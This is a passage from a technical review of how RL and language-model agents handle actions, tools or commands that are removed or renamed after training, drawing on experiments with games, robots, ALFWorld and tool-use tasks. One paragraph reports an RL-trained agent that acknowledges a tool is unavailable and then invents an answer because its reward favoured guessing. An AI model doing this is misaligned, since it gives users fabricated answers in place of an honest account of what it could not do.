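Training under the same conditions as the test can also make an agent perform worse. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of agents in 60 variants of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. One group trained with noise added to the game and the other trained without it. Both then played the noisy version, and in several variants the group trained without noise scored higher. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn the basic strokes better indoors, away from the wind.

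The noise changes what happens after a move. In a game with N possible states, suppose a move normally leads to a particular next state with probability p. Before each game, the software draws a random number ω for every possible transition and replaces p with

(N p + ω) / (N + sum of all the ω for that move)

A move can then occasionally lead to a state that would normally be impossible. The random numbers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the mild version and 0.5 in the strong one.

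Most of the agents stored a separate value for each state and action. They learned with either Q-learning or SARSA, a similar method that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the one it rates highest. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged results over 500 agents. The effect also appeared with changes easier to interpret, such as ghosts in PacMan that could teleport.

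No policy can do better in the noisy game than an optimal policy for that game, so the effect must come from imperfect learning. Within 1,000 games, the noise kept some agents from finding a policy as good as the one that others learned without it. Training with restrictions could hurt performance for the same reason.

Bono and colleagues also checked which combinations of states and actions the agents had tried. Agents trained without noise did at least as well as those trained with noise when both groups had explored much the same combinations, but tended to do worse when the combinations differed. So training without noise works well only if the agent still experiences the situations it will face in the test.

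This condition is harder to meet when a restriction blocks actions. The noise leaves every move available, and because the random numbers average zero, it doesn't systematically favour any move. It probably lowers the values of the moves in a given state by similar amounts, so the best move without noise is often still the best with it. Agents that train without noise can then learn the right ranking from cleaner data.

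Blocking an action takes away the agent's first choice, and a persistent restriction can also change how the remaining actions rank. A PacMan agent that learned to turn left at a junction can still choose left in the noisy game, and will usually move left. If left is blocked, the agent has to choose between turning right and going straight, and it may have rarely tried either.

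## Can training prepare an agent for restrictions nobody foresaw?

Training can prepare an agent for an unforeseen restriction, but mainly when an almost equally good alternative remains. Agents that practise with many different sets of actions get better at using whatever is available, including tools they have never used. Agents that learn several distinct solutions to a task can switch when one stops working, though they usually need a few trial runs to find which one to use. An agent with a model of its environment can make a new plan without trial runs if it knows what is blocked and for how long.

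### Practice with varying sets of actions

In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) trained agents with one set of actions and tested them with another. In their main environment, a physics puzzle called CREATE, the agent places tools such as ramps, trampolines and cannons on a screen to guide a ball to a goal. The agents trained with about half of the 2,111 tools, and the tests used only tools they had never seen.

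An ordinary network has one output per action, so it has no output for a new tool. This agent instead receives a description of each available tool. One network produces the descriptions from recordings of a test ball bouncing off each tool at various angles and speeds. Another network scores each available tool from its description and the current state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Since the same network scores every tool, the list can have any length.

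In each training episode, the agents had only a random subset of the training tools. When the researchers made all the training tools available in every episode, the agents scored higher in training but did worse with new tools, because they had learned to rely on particular ones. Giving agents a bonus for varied choices also usually helped. Without it, an agent that recommended products did well in training by favouring certain products, then did much worse with new ones.

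The researchers also tested a method close to projection, in which an ordinary policy picked a familiar tool and the software replaced it with the available tool whose description was most similar. This worked poorly with new tools. Two tools can deflect a test ball similarly but still differ in the respect that matters for the puzzle.

These experiments test new actions, whereas a deployment restriction only removes actions. The restricted agent's task is easier in one respect, because it has already had the chance to try every action that remains. But random subsets are mild restrictions. If the software draws dozens of tools at random from a large collection, the agent will probably still have a ramp of roughly the right angle. An operator who bans every tool that can throw the ball upwards also removes the close substitutes.

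A harder test, closer to this case, trained the agents with tools such as trampolines and cannons, then gave them fans and conveyor belts instead. They still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles, though the gap between training and test results was wider. Even here, the new tools may have made up for some of what the agents had lost. No test gave the agents only some of their familiar tools, which would have measured the effect of a restriction alone.

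Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, reduced the number of recordings per tool from 45 to between five and nine. With five recordings per tool, their method got the ball to the goal in 23 percent of episodes of one CREATE task, compared with 3 percent for the earlier method. Much of the improvement came from adding artificial tools during training, each with a description that blended those of two real tools. Without the artificial tools, the success rate was 7 percent. An agent that has only lost some tools doesn't need recordings of the others, but it may well benefit from the same variety in training.

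### When one action is useful only with another

Scoring each action separately doesn't account for how an action's value can depend on which other actions are available. *Know Your Action Set* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the task of hanging a picture, where placing a nail is a good first step only if there is a hammer. In the model of Boutilier and colleagues, one ranking of actions per state was enough because the environment drew a fresh set of available actions at every step. In the setting of Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, the set stays the same for the whole episode, so a hammer that is missing now will also be missing later, and the ranking has to change with the set.

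The AGILE network links every available action to every other. An attention mechanism learns how relevant the other actions are to each action, and adds information about the relevant ones to that action's description. The description of a nail, for example, can then reflect whether a hammer is available. The network scores each action using this enriched description, the state and a summary of all the available actions.

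One test of the idea used a small map where two rivers of lava lie between the agent and its goal. The agent dies if it enters lava, unless its next action is to dig the lava away, which takes a different skill for each river. Each episode offers two of four special skills, so each digging skill is available half of the time. The agent has to step into the lava before it can dig, so it needs to know beforehand whether it will be able to dig.

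All the agents learned to reach the goal every time. Those whose networks received no information about which skills were available always took the long way round, even when they could have dug a shortcut. A mask prevented them from choosing unavailable skills, but it came too late to help them decide whether to enter the lava. The agents whose networks received this information used the shortcuts when they could.

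An agent trained with every skill available would presumably learn to walk straight into the lava, and would die there if a restriction removed its digging skill. The uninformed agents, which practiced with varying sets of skills, at least learned to be cautious. But the lava task has only six possible pairs of special skills, and the agents trained with all of them, so the results can't show how they would handle an unfamiliar combination.

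The researchers also adapted CREATE so that many tools need an activator (a cannon needs fire, for example), and tested the agents with unseen tools. AGILE performed 30 to 50 percent better than versions whose scoring network received only a summary of the available tools. In tasks with simpler relations between actions, it performed 5 to 20 percent better.

### What a mask hides during training

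An agent that always trains with a mask may do badly if it stops receiving the list of allowed actions while the restriction still applies.

In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, the drop from 40 points to about 17 mentioned earlier occurred on the largest map. Agents that lost their mask still averaged 33.5 points on the smallest map and 25.9 on the next smallest. On the largest, they spent about 150 of at most 200 steps trying to command units at invalid locations. On the three larger maps, they still scored far higher than agents trained with penalties for invalid actions, which never averaged more than 1 point there.

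Zabounidis and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. The best of their agents trained with only a mask scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it.

Training without a mask causes the problem described earlier with the corridor and the staircase, which they call valid action suppression. Because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, an action that is useless in the corridor also loses probability at the staircase. For an unvisited state s*, each update adds to the suppression by an amount

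κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)]

Here η is the learning rate, and φ(s) is the list of numbers the network computes from state s just before its final layer. E is the average over the states the agent visits, and c(s) is larger when the action is more probable and when it is worse than the policy's average choice. The effect is therefore strong when the network represents the staircase and the corridor similarly.

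In Craftax, the probability of descending at a staircase started at 2.3 percent and fell below 0.01 percent within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1 percent for more than 100 million frames. A bonus for varied choices prevents the probability from falling all the way to zero, but the guaranteed minimum is only

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

where r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the bonus. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to e^(−10,000). The actual probability may be much higher, but the guarantee is worthless in practice.

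One remedy is to teach the network to predict the action mask while training with it. Each action gets a small classifier that estimates from the network's internal representation whether the action is valid. During training, a classifier's mistakes are weighted by how much they would change the agent's behaviour. Learning to predict the mask forces the network to represent staircases and corridors differently.

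The best agent scored 43.2 in Craftax with predicted masks, about 11 percent lower than the 48.8 it scored with a supplied mask. The 2 percent difference mentioned earlier is between 43.2 and 43.9, the score of an agent trained without any mask.

This method prepares an agent to act without its mask, but it doesn't prepare the agent for a new restriction. For example, if an operator later closes a staircase without changing how it looks, the classifier will still predict that the agent can descend.

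### Learning several solutions to one task

An alternative is to train the agent without restrictions but have it learn more than one way to do the task. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) compares this to a person who remembers several paths through a forest and can use another if the shortest is blocked.

Their method, SMERL, trains a single network that behaves differently depending on an extra input z, so that each value of z is in effect a separate policy. Another network, the discriminator, tries to identify z from the states the policy visits. The training reward is

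r + α [log q(z | s′) − log p(z)]

where q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct z, p(z) is the chance of guessing it without looking, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus rewards each policy for going where the others don't. A policy receives it only while its return is within ε of the best known return, since otherwise the policies could become distinctive by failing in different ways.

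The researchers trained five policies for each of three simulated robots, then tested them by putting an obstacle in the way, pushing on a joint or disabling some of the motors for up to 100 steps. Each policy had one trial in the changed environment. The best one then ran five more times, and the researchers reported its average over those runs. The first trials give the agent some data from the restricted environment, which the strict definition of a restriction after training doesn't allow.

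The table shows one training run for a hopping robot that has to move forward at a set speed.

| Obstacle height | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 663.9 | 658.0 | 612.6 | 630.0 | 630.8 |
| 0.3 | 514.1 | 604.6 | 608.4 | 631.5 | 600.7 |
| 0.5 | 528.3 | 562.3 | 539.1 | 552.5 | 546.7 |

Policy 1 is the best without an obstacle but the worst with an obstacle of height 0.3, where it loses about 150 points. Switching to policy 4 reduces the loss to 32. With the higher obstacle, all five policies score well below their results without an obstacle, and switching from policy 1 to the best of the others gains only 34 points. For another robot, the same policy was best at every obstacle height, so that robot never needed to switch.

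SMERL did at least as well as a standard algorithm, SAC, on all three robots and all three kinds of change, whether SAC had one policy or five. The comparison with five policies matters because having several attempts is itself an advantage. SAC with five policies beat SAC with one in eight of the nine combinations of robot and change, even though nothing encouraged its policies to differ. The averages come from only three training runs, and the researchers chose ε and α using one of the obstacle tests, which may have slightly favoured SMERL.

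The comparison also included an agent trained against an adversary that pushed on its body. This agent handled pushes and motor failures better than a single SAC policy did, but it handled obstacles worse. Practice with pushes carried over to motor failures, which affect the robot's balance in a similar way, but not to blocked paths.

#### Which restrictions a repertoire can cover

Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough repertoire contains the best policy for any changed environment, provided that this policy behaves the same way in the original environment and its return there is within ε of the optimum.

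A restriction that only removes actions always meets the condition on behaviour, because a policy that uses only allowed actions does the same thing with or without the restriction. Its return is also the same in both cases, so the other condition becomes

U_max − R_max ≤ ε

The unavoidable loss must be no larger than ε. When this holds, an agent with a policy for every near-optimal way of doing the task, and a reliable way to choose among those policies, would have zero shortfall. The proof requires that complete set, but the experiments used five policies.

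In the left-or-right example, going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 8. Kumar and colleagues set ε to 10 percent of the best return in the robot tasks, which would be 1 here. A policy that goes right would then earn too little to receive the bonus, so training would not encourage the agent to keep that option. If a restriction blocked the reward of 10, the agent might know only different ways of going left.

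A larger ε covers more severe restrictions but admits worse policies. In one of the robot tasks with motor failures, an agent that received the diversity bonus regardless of its return did better than SMERL. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) instead reports a result that favors keeping skills close to optimal. Its method, URSA, builds a repertoire of skills on a real walking robot, which recovered within eight trials after damage to one leg. But when a leg failed completely, a rival method that kept its skills close to optimal did better than URSA.

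A bonus for diversity doesn't always produce useful alternatives. In *Trajectory First* (2025), most of the policies trained with one such method took similar safe routes around a group of obstacles. In a task where a robot had to press a button, the policies often all pressed it with the same part of the robot, so they would be of little use if that part broke.

*Dual-Force* (2025) had more success with blocked paths. It trained a robot from recordings of an expert that got past a box by going over it or round either side. When fences blocked the left, the right or both sides, the robot still reached the goal with some of the skills it had learned. With one side blocked, several of these skills did better than a policy trained to imitate the expert. The recordings contained all three routes, so the robot didn't have to discover them.

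### Robots with failed joints

Two common faults in legged robots are a joint that locks and a motor that loses power. Kumar and colleagues simulated a motor failure by setting the motor's command to zero. This only restricts the robot's actions, because the healthy robot could have given the same command. A locked joint restricts the robot's actions and also changes how the body responds to the other motors.

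Many recent walking robots practise with the faults they will face. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-kilogram four-legged robot in simulations where motors lost power at random moments. During training, the critic receives data on which joints have failed. The actor receives the shape of the terrain but has to infer any fault from the robot's recent motion. An extra training loss helps the actor do this by pushing its internal representation towards the critic's, so the robot can adapt to a fault without being told about it. The tests, in simulation and on the real robot, used the same kind of fault, power loss.

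In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller robot a separate specialist network for each type of leg failure. A detector identifies the failure from the robot's recent motion and activates the matching specialist. In simulation, this system did about as well as a single network when nothing was broken, and outperformed it by a wider margin as the failures became more severe. But the detector can only select from the failures on its list, so if something else breaks, it has to activate a specialist trained for a different problem.

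These results show that a robot can learn to handle anticipated faults, and even to recognise them unaided. But *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a walking robot that has an arm, notes in its review of earlier work that preparing a robot for a predefined set of faults doesn't fully prepare it for unfamiliar ones.

Several projects handle unfamiliar faults by letting the robot experiment after the damage. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) sets a particularly strict test, in which a soft robot with a new body and a new actuator failure gets nine complete trials, with no stored repertoire and no retraining, though it may fall back on its original gait if it finds nothing better. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) has a robot choose from stored gaits and revise its estimate of how each will perform over repeated use, which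 matters because one good trial can be luck and the robot needs a gait that works every time.

Such trials are acceptable if a failed attempt only makes a robot walk badly for a few seconds, but much less so for a drone that has lost a motor in mid-air and could crash.

### Replanning with a model

An agent with a model of where its actions lead can avoid some trials in the real environment. It removes the blocked actions from the model and finds the best plan using the rest. This can help most when a restriction persists and changes the value of earlier choices, as with the lava. For a restriction that lasts a single step, accurate action values already identify the best remaining action, so replanning adds nothing.

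*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests replanning with Dyna-Q, a method that learns a model of the environment as well as action values. When a new obstacle appears on the map, the agent uses its model to simulate possible moves and picks a safe one that leads towards the goal. If it looks far enough ahead and takes no random actions, it finds the shortest remaining route without retraining. If it looks less far ahead, it can get stuck in a loop, like the navigation agents in Grams's experiments, though occasional random moves help it escape.

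In another test, a closed door blocks one route, and a second route leads around it. The agent should go around if the door will stay closed until step 7 or later. The map is the same no matter when the door opens, so to choose a route the agent must know how long the door will stay closed, as well as where each action leads. A planner that treats every closed door as permanent will sometimes take a needless detour, while one that always expects the door to open at the next step may wait forever.

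If the agent doesn't know the opening time, it needs at least a probability. It also helps to know whether restrictions tend to occur together, since one blocked road may make the next more likely to be blocked. *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) compares its planners with an ideal one that knows the status of every obstacle in advance.

A model can also help an agent prepare before anything is blocked. *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (2026) finds the shortest path on a map, places an imaginary obstacle on that path, finds the shortest path that remains, and repeats. This produces a collection of short but different routes. Obstacles placed at random would often leave the shortest path unchanged. The same reasoning suggests that an agent would learn more from practice if its designer removed the actions it relies on most rather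 than random ones.

A model learned without restrictions may also be inaccurate for actions and places the agent rarely tried, and it contains no information about how long a restriction will last. Someone has to supply that information, or the agent has to gather it after the restriction begins.

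## Do language-model agents cope when tools or commands are taken away?

Language-model agents often find another way when they lose an option, but they fail more often, even on tasks that are still possible. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, trained an agent that completed 99 percent of a set of household tasks normally and 78 percent when one kind of location was off limits, although all of the tasks could still be solved. Other experiments show that training on a fixed set of tools can make a model less flexible. Adding tool faults to the training data helps, but mostly with the kinds of fault in the data.

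### Tokens and commands

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The text so far is therefore the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. If x is the input and the output consists of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the probability of the whole output is

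π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × π(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

An agent built on such a model also acts on a larger scale, by writing commands such as "go to cabinet 1" or a call to a search tool. Other software runs each command and adds the result to the text. At this level, the base action set is the list of commands that the software accepts, though the model can write anything, including commands that don't exist.

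A designer can restrict a language-model agent by stating a rule in its text input, such as "do not open the drawers". The agent can read a rule that nobody thought of during training, but it can also break it. The navigation agents had no input for such a rule. The designer can instead have the software reject the command, though the agent may discover this only by trying it. With both methods, the agent knows the rule and cannot break it.

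Most of the agents in this research went through one or both of two kinds of extra training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded attempts at a task, usually successful ones. Reinforcement learning often uses GRPO, a method that has the model try the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward r_i with the others:

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

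GRPO makes tokens from attempts with a positive A_i more probable. It has no critic, so the trained agent has no estimates of the return from its other commands. If its preferred command is blocked, the agent has to rely on the probabilities it learned and any alternatives it can work out by reasoning in text.

### Household tasks with a location off limits

Fu and colleagues' experiment used two agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and were trained with a variant of GRPO. One was rewarded only for completing the task, while the other was also rewarded for going to different places on different attempts.

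To calculate this credit, the researchers recorded what share of an agent's moves went to each location. These shares form a list z_i for attempt i. With eight attempts per task, the credit is the average distance from the other seven lists:

c_i = (1/7) × (sum of ‖z_i − z_j‖ over the other attempts j)

They standardised this number within the group, multiplied it by 0.5 and added it to the attempt's advantage. Giving all eight attempts the same bonus for variety would have had no effect, because the method subtracts the group average. Unlike SMERL, the method for learning several solutions described earlier, this one also gives credit to failed attempts.

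The test used 15 tasks in which the required object could be found in two kinds of location, such as a ladle on the dining table and another on a countertop. The researchers ran each task twice, ruling out one kind of location and then the other, which made 30 cases with eight attempts each. In one condition, the instructions listed the locations to avoid, but the agent could still go there. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without visiting them. In the other condition, the locations were unavailable and the agent wasn't told. The first time it tried to use one, it used up a step and discovered the problem. After that, the list of permitted commands left those locations out.

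| Condition | Task reward only | With credit for variety |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Locations forbidden by instruction | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Locations unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

This experiment comes unusually close to measuring the shortfall, because the researchers checked that every restricted case could be solved within the 50-step limit, even after one failed attempt to use a blocked location. Almost all of the loss in success rate was therefore avoidable. When locations were unavailable, the agent trained on task reward alone failed in 22 percent of attempts, and the more varied agent failed in 15 percent. The lost step can explain few of these failures, because successful attempts at ordinary ALFWorld tasks took only about nine steps on average.

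The averages may also hide how badly the agents did when they lost their first choice. If an agent always looked for the ladle on the dining table, ruling out the countertop would not affect it. All the extra failures would then come from the half of cases that ruled out its first choice, and the first agent would have failed in more than 40 percent of those.

Language-model agents do form habits of this kind. In one task, putting a spray bottle in a cabinet, an agent trained only on task reward took the same route in seven of eight attempts. An agent that also received a smaller reward for variety used three routes, one of them shorter.

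The agent with varied training succeeded in 18 more of 240 attempts than the other agent when the locations were unavailable, and in 20 more of 240 with the instruction. Each agent had only one training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Neither agent trained with restrictions, so the experiment doesn't measure whether such training helps.

### A system designer with fewer choices

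*Dynamic Harness Search* restricts a different kind of policy, whose actions are design decisions. For each question, a small model called the architect decides which agents work on it, what instructions they get and which tools they may use. A larger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then plays all the agents. The architect is built on Gemma 4 E2B and has a separate output for each of 40 actions, such as adding a planner or giving an agent a calculator. It learned from the results of designs Gemini had carried out.

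The researchers removed most of a trained architect's actions without retraining it. They ran each version three times on 500 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one supplied passage.

| Actions allowed | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.4% | – |
| Granting tools only | 67.9% | 1.5 (0.1 to 3.1) |
| Adding instructions only | 60.3% | 9.1 (6.4 to 12.0) |

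The restrictions were more severe than these labels suggest. Every design starts with a single agent, the Coder, and neither restricted version could add another. Most of the tool and instruction actions apply to other agents, so these actions were useless. With tools only, the architect could give the Coder any combination of a file reader, a file writer and a calculator. That left eight possible designs instead of millions, but the architect still lost only 1.5 points.

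When limited to instructions, the architect had four to choose from: the Coder should think before writing code, write concise code, follow Excel's rules for formulas, or handle division by zero. None of these helps much with a question about, say, two film directors. Gemini scored 67.9 percent on the full set of HotpotQA questions when it answered them directly, so the architect's restricted designs may have been worse than no design.

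The restriction was persistent, but there is reason to expect less harm from that than in the left-or-right example. The architect's value estimate predicts how well a design would do if Gemini ran it as it stands, so it doesn't depend on what the architect could add next. Before settling on a design, the architect also searches through sequences of actions, and under the restriction it considers only sequences it can carry out. But its action probabilities still come from unrestricted training and could steer the search toward poor sequences.

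Nobody trained an architect under the same restrictions for comparison. But the tools-only version has only eight available designs, so running all of them on every question would take little compute and would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

### Old names for commands

Renaming a command, unlike removing it, leaves the agent able to do everything it could do before. If the agent is told the new name, the best possible return stays the same, so any drop in performance is shortfall.

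In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed commands to test whether fine-tuned agents understand them or have memorised them. Across 16 environments, they replaced the command names with synonyms in one version and with meaningless symbols in another. The agents still received a full description of what each command did.

The AgentLM models, versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on recordings of successful attempts, had the largest drops. In an online shopping task, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 50.2 with the original names, and 2.3 and 0 with the two sets of new names. GPT-3.5, which the researchers count among the models without such training, scored 46.0 with the original names, and 56.4 and 50.5 with the new ones.

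Some fine-tuned agents kept using the command names they had learned in training after those names changed. In one shopping task where "click" had become "press", an agent kept writing "click" even though its instructions listed only "find" and "press" as valid commands. In ALFWorld, another kept writing "go to" instead of "navigate to" even after repeated messages that the command was invalid. Models without the fine-tuning almost never made these mistakes.

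Newer models held up better. Qwen3-14B improved from 9.6 to 88.9 in the shopping task through fine-tuning, and still scored 84.0 and 81.8 with the new names. In ALFWorld, however, the same kind of training did more harm than good once the names changed:

| Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld | Original names | New names, first version | New names, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
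| After fine-tuning | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

Gu and colleagues also tried offering the old and new names side by side, both of them working. For each task, they compared how often the agent used the old name (n_old) and the new one (n_new), using the ratio

(n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1)

and took the geometric mean over all tasks. A result of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, AgentLM-70B scored 9.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.96. But in the shopping task, AgentLM-70B scored only 0.93, although it had failed almost completely there once the old names stopped working. An agent's preference between two available commands is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave when one of them is gone.

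Agents that weren't fine-tuned on a task may also have trouble with new names. GPT-5-mini, which wasn't fine-tuned on these tasks, was fairly stable in most environments, but its score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 in one version of the shopping task. It is the most recent commercial model in the study, but it was the small version of a 2025 model. We can't tell from its results, or from those of the 7-billion-parameter agents, how the strongest models of late 2026 would cope.

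### Forbidden and failing tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with supervised training and with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The agent answered questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, including one that returned a place's coordinates and another that calculated ticket prices. Names and phone numbers were random strings, so the model couldn't already know the answers. With the tools unchanged, accuracy rose from about 29 percent before training to 82 percent with supervised training and 91 percent with reinforcement learning.

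The researchers then changed the tools in several ways. They kept a familiar tool's name but rewrote its description to forbid its old use, and supplied a new tool for that job. They made a tool return a message that it was obsolete and that the agent should use another. They reversed some lookups, so that a tool for finding a name from a phone number now found the number from the name. They also made a necessary tool fail with no replacement; the agent should then say that the question can't be answered.

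The table shows the results for supervised training. The first three columns of figures show the change in accuracy relative to accuracy with unchanged tools, so −50 percent means accuracy halved. The last column shows how often the agent correctly declined to answer. The bottom row is for an agent whose training data included tool faults.

| Agent | Familiar tool forbidden | Redirected to another tool | Lookups reversed | Declined when no tool worked |
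|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −29.8% | −8.5% | −8.5% | 12.2% |
| After 200 steps | −67.7% | −48.2% | −39.9% | 0.3% |
| After 800 steps | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| After 800 steps, with faults | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

Supervised training made the agent much more sensitive to all of these changes. The rate of calls to the forbidden ticket-price tool rose from 1.6 percent in the untrained model to 37.9 percent after 200 training steps. Even so, the agent trained for 600 steps answered 39.8 percent of questions correctly in the forbidden-tool test, almost twice the untrained model's 20.6 percent.

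In all three accuracy tests, the relative loss was greatest after 200 training steps and smaller after 800, so more training didn't always make things worse. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a database task when they trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data. Its score with renamed commands fell at first, while its score with the original commands rose. The renamed-command score then recovered. Stopping training at the first good score with the original commands might therefore produce an especially inflexible agent.

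The agents trained by reinforcement learning generally coped better. When they received a message to use a different tool, they switched to it, whereas supervised agents often carried on as if the first call had worked. With a single tool renamed, the final reinforcement-learning agent was 88 to 92 percent accurate, depending on the tool, and the final supervised agent was 75 to 82 percent accurate. Lv and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pay attention to results during reinforcement learning because ignoring an error reduced its reward. The recordings used for supervised training contained only successful calls, so the agent could imitate them without reading the results.

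Both kinds of agent had trouble when a tool returned nothing and gave no error message, and this got worse with more training. Both also did badly when the lookups ran in reverse, often assuming that the old order still applied although the descriptions contradicted this. The reversed-lookup test most resembles a persistent restriction, because the agent has to plan a new sequence of calls instead of replacing one call with another.

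When no working tool was left, the supervised agent ignored the error and gave an answer anyway. The reinforcement-learning agent usually noted that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer, because its reward favored guessing. A correct answer earned 0.8 and the right format 0.2, and every training question had an answer. Declining could therefore earn at most 0.2, which a guess in the right format earned even if it was wrong.

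### Does training with tool faults help?

Lv and colleagues altered 30 percent of the training examples for the agent in the table's bottom row. Some of the altered examples contained an unexpected message from a tool, followed by a suitable correction. Some ended in an error that made the task impossible, so the agent had to stop. Others used reworded tool names and descriptions. The training was supervised, so the result doesn't show whether the same mixture would help in reinforcement learning.

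The improvement was large, and the agent's accuracy on questions that were still answerable stayed within 10 percent of normal. An agent that had simply learned to give up would have done worse on those questions.

But each kind of fault taught a fairly specific lesson:

| Faults in training | Familiar tool forbidden | Redirected to another tool | Lookups reversed | Declined when no tool worked |
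|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected messages only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Impossible tasks only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

An agent that had learned to recover from tool errors almost never recognised when recovery was impossible, and one that had learned when to stop was little better at switching tools. Rewording was the exception. It also helped with reversed lookups, presumably because it forced the agent to read the descriptions.

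The researchers kept the specific test variations out of the training data, but the types overlap. Some of the unexpected messages in training redirected the agent to another tool, which is what the second test measures. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a new type of restriction, as it was for the robots that practised with the faults they would later face.

Raising the share of altered examples to 40 percent made the results slightly worse on all four tests, so adding more faults does not always help.

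### When the model could manage without the tool

How much an agent loses when a tool is removed also depends on what the model can answer without it. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct try each question five times without tools. It failed all five times on only 3 percent of school arithmetic problems, but on 76 percent of HotpotQA questions (this time without the supplied passages) and 93 percent of questions in MuSiQue, a harder set that requires combining several facts. If an operator took away the search tool, this model could not avoid most of the loss on MuSiQue, because no other action could supply the missing facts. Losing a calculator should make very little difference to its results on the arithmetic problems.

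An agent may still rely on a tool it doesn't need. Search-R1, a widely used training method, rewards the agent only for a correct final answer, so it reinforces unnecessary searches in a successful attempt as much as useful ones. On questions the original model could answer from memory, an agent trained this way with PPO used search 82.6 percent of the time.

Kumar, Wu and Suley instead trained a critic to estimate the probability of a correct final answer before and after each search, and credited the search with the difference. If the model already knew the answer, searching hardly changed the estimate, so it received almost no credit. The resulting agent used tools on 38.6 percent of those questions and got 87.0 percent of them right, compared with 77.2 percent for the Search-R1 agent. When it needed a tool, it used one 97.8 percent of the time.

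These figures don't show how the agent would cope if a tool were taken away on a question where it would have used it, because the agent chose when to do without a tool that was still available. Removing a tool should do less harm to an agent that depends on it less, but these figures can't confirm that.

### Restricting the output token by token

A designer can also prevent a language model from writing a forbidden command by applying discrete masking to tokens. At each step, the software rules out every token that could not lead to an allowed command. The output is always valid, but the method can favour a command that the model gave a very low probability.

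Suppose an agent writes two-word commands, and a new rule puts the drawer off limits. These are its (invented) probabilities:

| First word | Second word | Probability of the command | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open (60%) | drawer (95%) | 57% | No |
| open (60%) | box (5%) | 3% | Yes |
| search (40%) | shelf (80%) | 32% | Yes |
| search (40%) | drawer (20%) | 8% | No |

The allowed commands have a total probability of 35 percent. If we keep their proportions, "search shelf" should get 32/35, or 91 percent, and "open box" 9 percent. This method conditions on the whole answer being valid, so it gives the same results as letting the model write freely and discarding every command that breaks the rule.

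Masking token by token gives a different result. Both first words can lead to an allowed command, so the mask permits both, and the model writes "open" 60 percent of the time. The mask then removes "drawer" and leaves only "box". The agent therefore opens the box 60 percent of the time, although it originally gave that command a probability of 3 percent.

The cause is the same as in the left-or-right example. The model chose "open" because "drawer" would usually follow, and the mask acts one step too late. To get the correct probabilities, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by W, the chance that the model would go on to finish with an allowed command if nothing restricted it. Here W is 0.05 after "open" and 0.8 after "search", and

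0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32

which are the proportions we want. W does the job of a value function: it tells the software at the first word what the restriction will do to the second.

W is hard to calculate for long outputs because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again avoids this calculation. It takes about three attempts on average here, but it can become as slow as it did for the drone. If the list of allowed commands is short, the simplest solution is to compute the probability of each complete command and choose among those.

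## What must a benchmark contain to measure this?

A benchmark for restrictions that appear after training has to show how much of an agent's lost return was avoidable. Its designer therefore needs to know the best return still possible under the restrictions, and has to compare agents that differ only in whether they trained with restrictions. Grams set five criteria for such a benchmark and built the navigation task to meet them. The criteria are useful, but a task can meet all five without showing whether an agent failed because of a poor policy or because no policy could have done better.

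### Five criteria for the task

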